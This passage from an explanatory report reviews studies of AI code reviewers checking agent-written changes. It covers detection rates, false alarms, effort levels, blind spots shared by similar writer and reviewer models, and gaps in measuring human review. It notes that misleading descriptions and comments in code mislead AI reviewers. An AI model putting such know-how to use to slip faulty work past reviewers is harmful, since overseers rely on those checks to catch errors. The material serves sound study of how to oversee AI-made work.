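A system can get a high detection rate by commenting on everything. In Litvak's test, the system that found the most errors made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which seven identified planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been correct, since the papers had faults besides the planted ones, but Litvak did not check. The score in Yang and colleagues' test doesn't count false alarms either.

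Nguyen and colleagues put one of the systems online, where users voted 407 comments up and 283 down. An AI model classified 38.5% of the downvoted comments as false alarms and another 17.3% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures can't establish the overall rate of false alarms.

Automated review can add considerable time. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company that introduced it. Pull requests took longer on average to close, and although developers acted on many of the automated comments, some were faulty or irrelevant.

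*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on 90 changes that agents wrote for the web toolkit Django. All 90 passed the usual automated tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to a stricter set of tests and the researchers' own checks.

Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any model and effort level. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high effort. Across all reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones.

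In earlier tests, about 17% of the Django changes that passed the ordinary tests were wrong. Out of 100 such changes, a reviewer with these average rates would reject 7 of the 17 wrong ones and 7 of the 83 correct ones. Half of its rejections would be false alarms, and about 12% of the changes it accepted would still be wrong, down from 17% without review. The improvement is modest but cheap, since even the Opus reviews cost about nine cents each.

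The labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Some of the accepted changes may therefore have been good enough. The lead researcher works on a tool that uses AI review in this way, though the results give little support for relying on it alone.

### Blind spots that writer and checker share

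An AI reviewer may repeat the writer's mistakes if both use the same or similar models. Using different models helps. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than the best one alone. Litvak's systems found 93 together, compared with 71 for the best. Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, and somebody would still have to sort through all their comments.

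Reviewing code with different models doesn't help if none of them has the necessary information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests of AI review on code that broke the rules of a particular profession. One program required aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how easy the rule was to infer from the code. Tests based on a written specification caught these errors, but somebody had to know the rule to write those tests.

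Human reviewers with the right background can supply such knowledge. That is a reason to keep a person involved even if an AI reviewer finds more bugs overall, and to choose someone who knows the subject, since another generalist might miss the same errors as the AI.

Models may also have memorized the same public code. Shen and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce a project's official fix from the bug report alone, and found that remembering the fix was associated with accepting wrong changes. Yang and colleagues found that misleading descriptions and comments in the code misled AI reviewers, and an agent writing code could easily produce these unintentionally. But none of these studies compared how well a model reviews its own work and another model's, so the size of the shared blind spot is unknown.

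### Where the detection rate is still a guess

Researchers have mostly measured how well other AI systems, rather than people, detect errors in AI-made work. The Claude 5.5 models caught 22% to 55% of agents' faulty changes, depending on the model and effort. The AI auditor that read the code and logs of automated research projects flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones.

The closest figure for people is an estimate that authors, reviewers and editors together removed only about 15% of the fabricated references in biology preprints before journals published the papers. References are easy to look up, so the rate is probably low more because people don't check them than because the errors are hard to find. It would be a poor guide to how many bugs or faulty experiments people miss.

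The rate at which people catch errors in agents' code has been inferred, not measured directly. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI-written changes, but nobody had independently counted the faults in those changes. Applying the 30% rate from medical papers would assume that reviewers find bugs in AI-written software as easily as they find flaws in a clinical trial that people ran. Direct measurements are also missing for legal arguments that misdescribe real cases and for papers by automated research systems.

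Repeating METR's blind comparison with human-written and AI-written changes that have known faults would show what share of the faults reviewers catch in each. The repeat could start with the 55 faulty Django changes, since only AI models reviewed them in Shen and colleagues' experiment.
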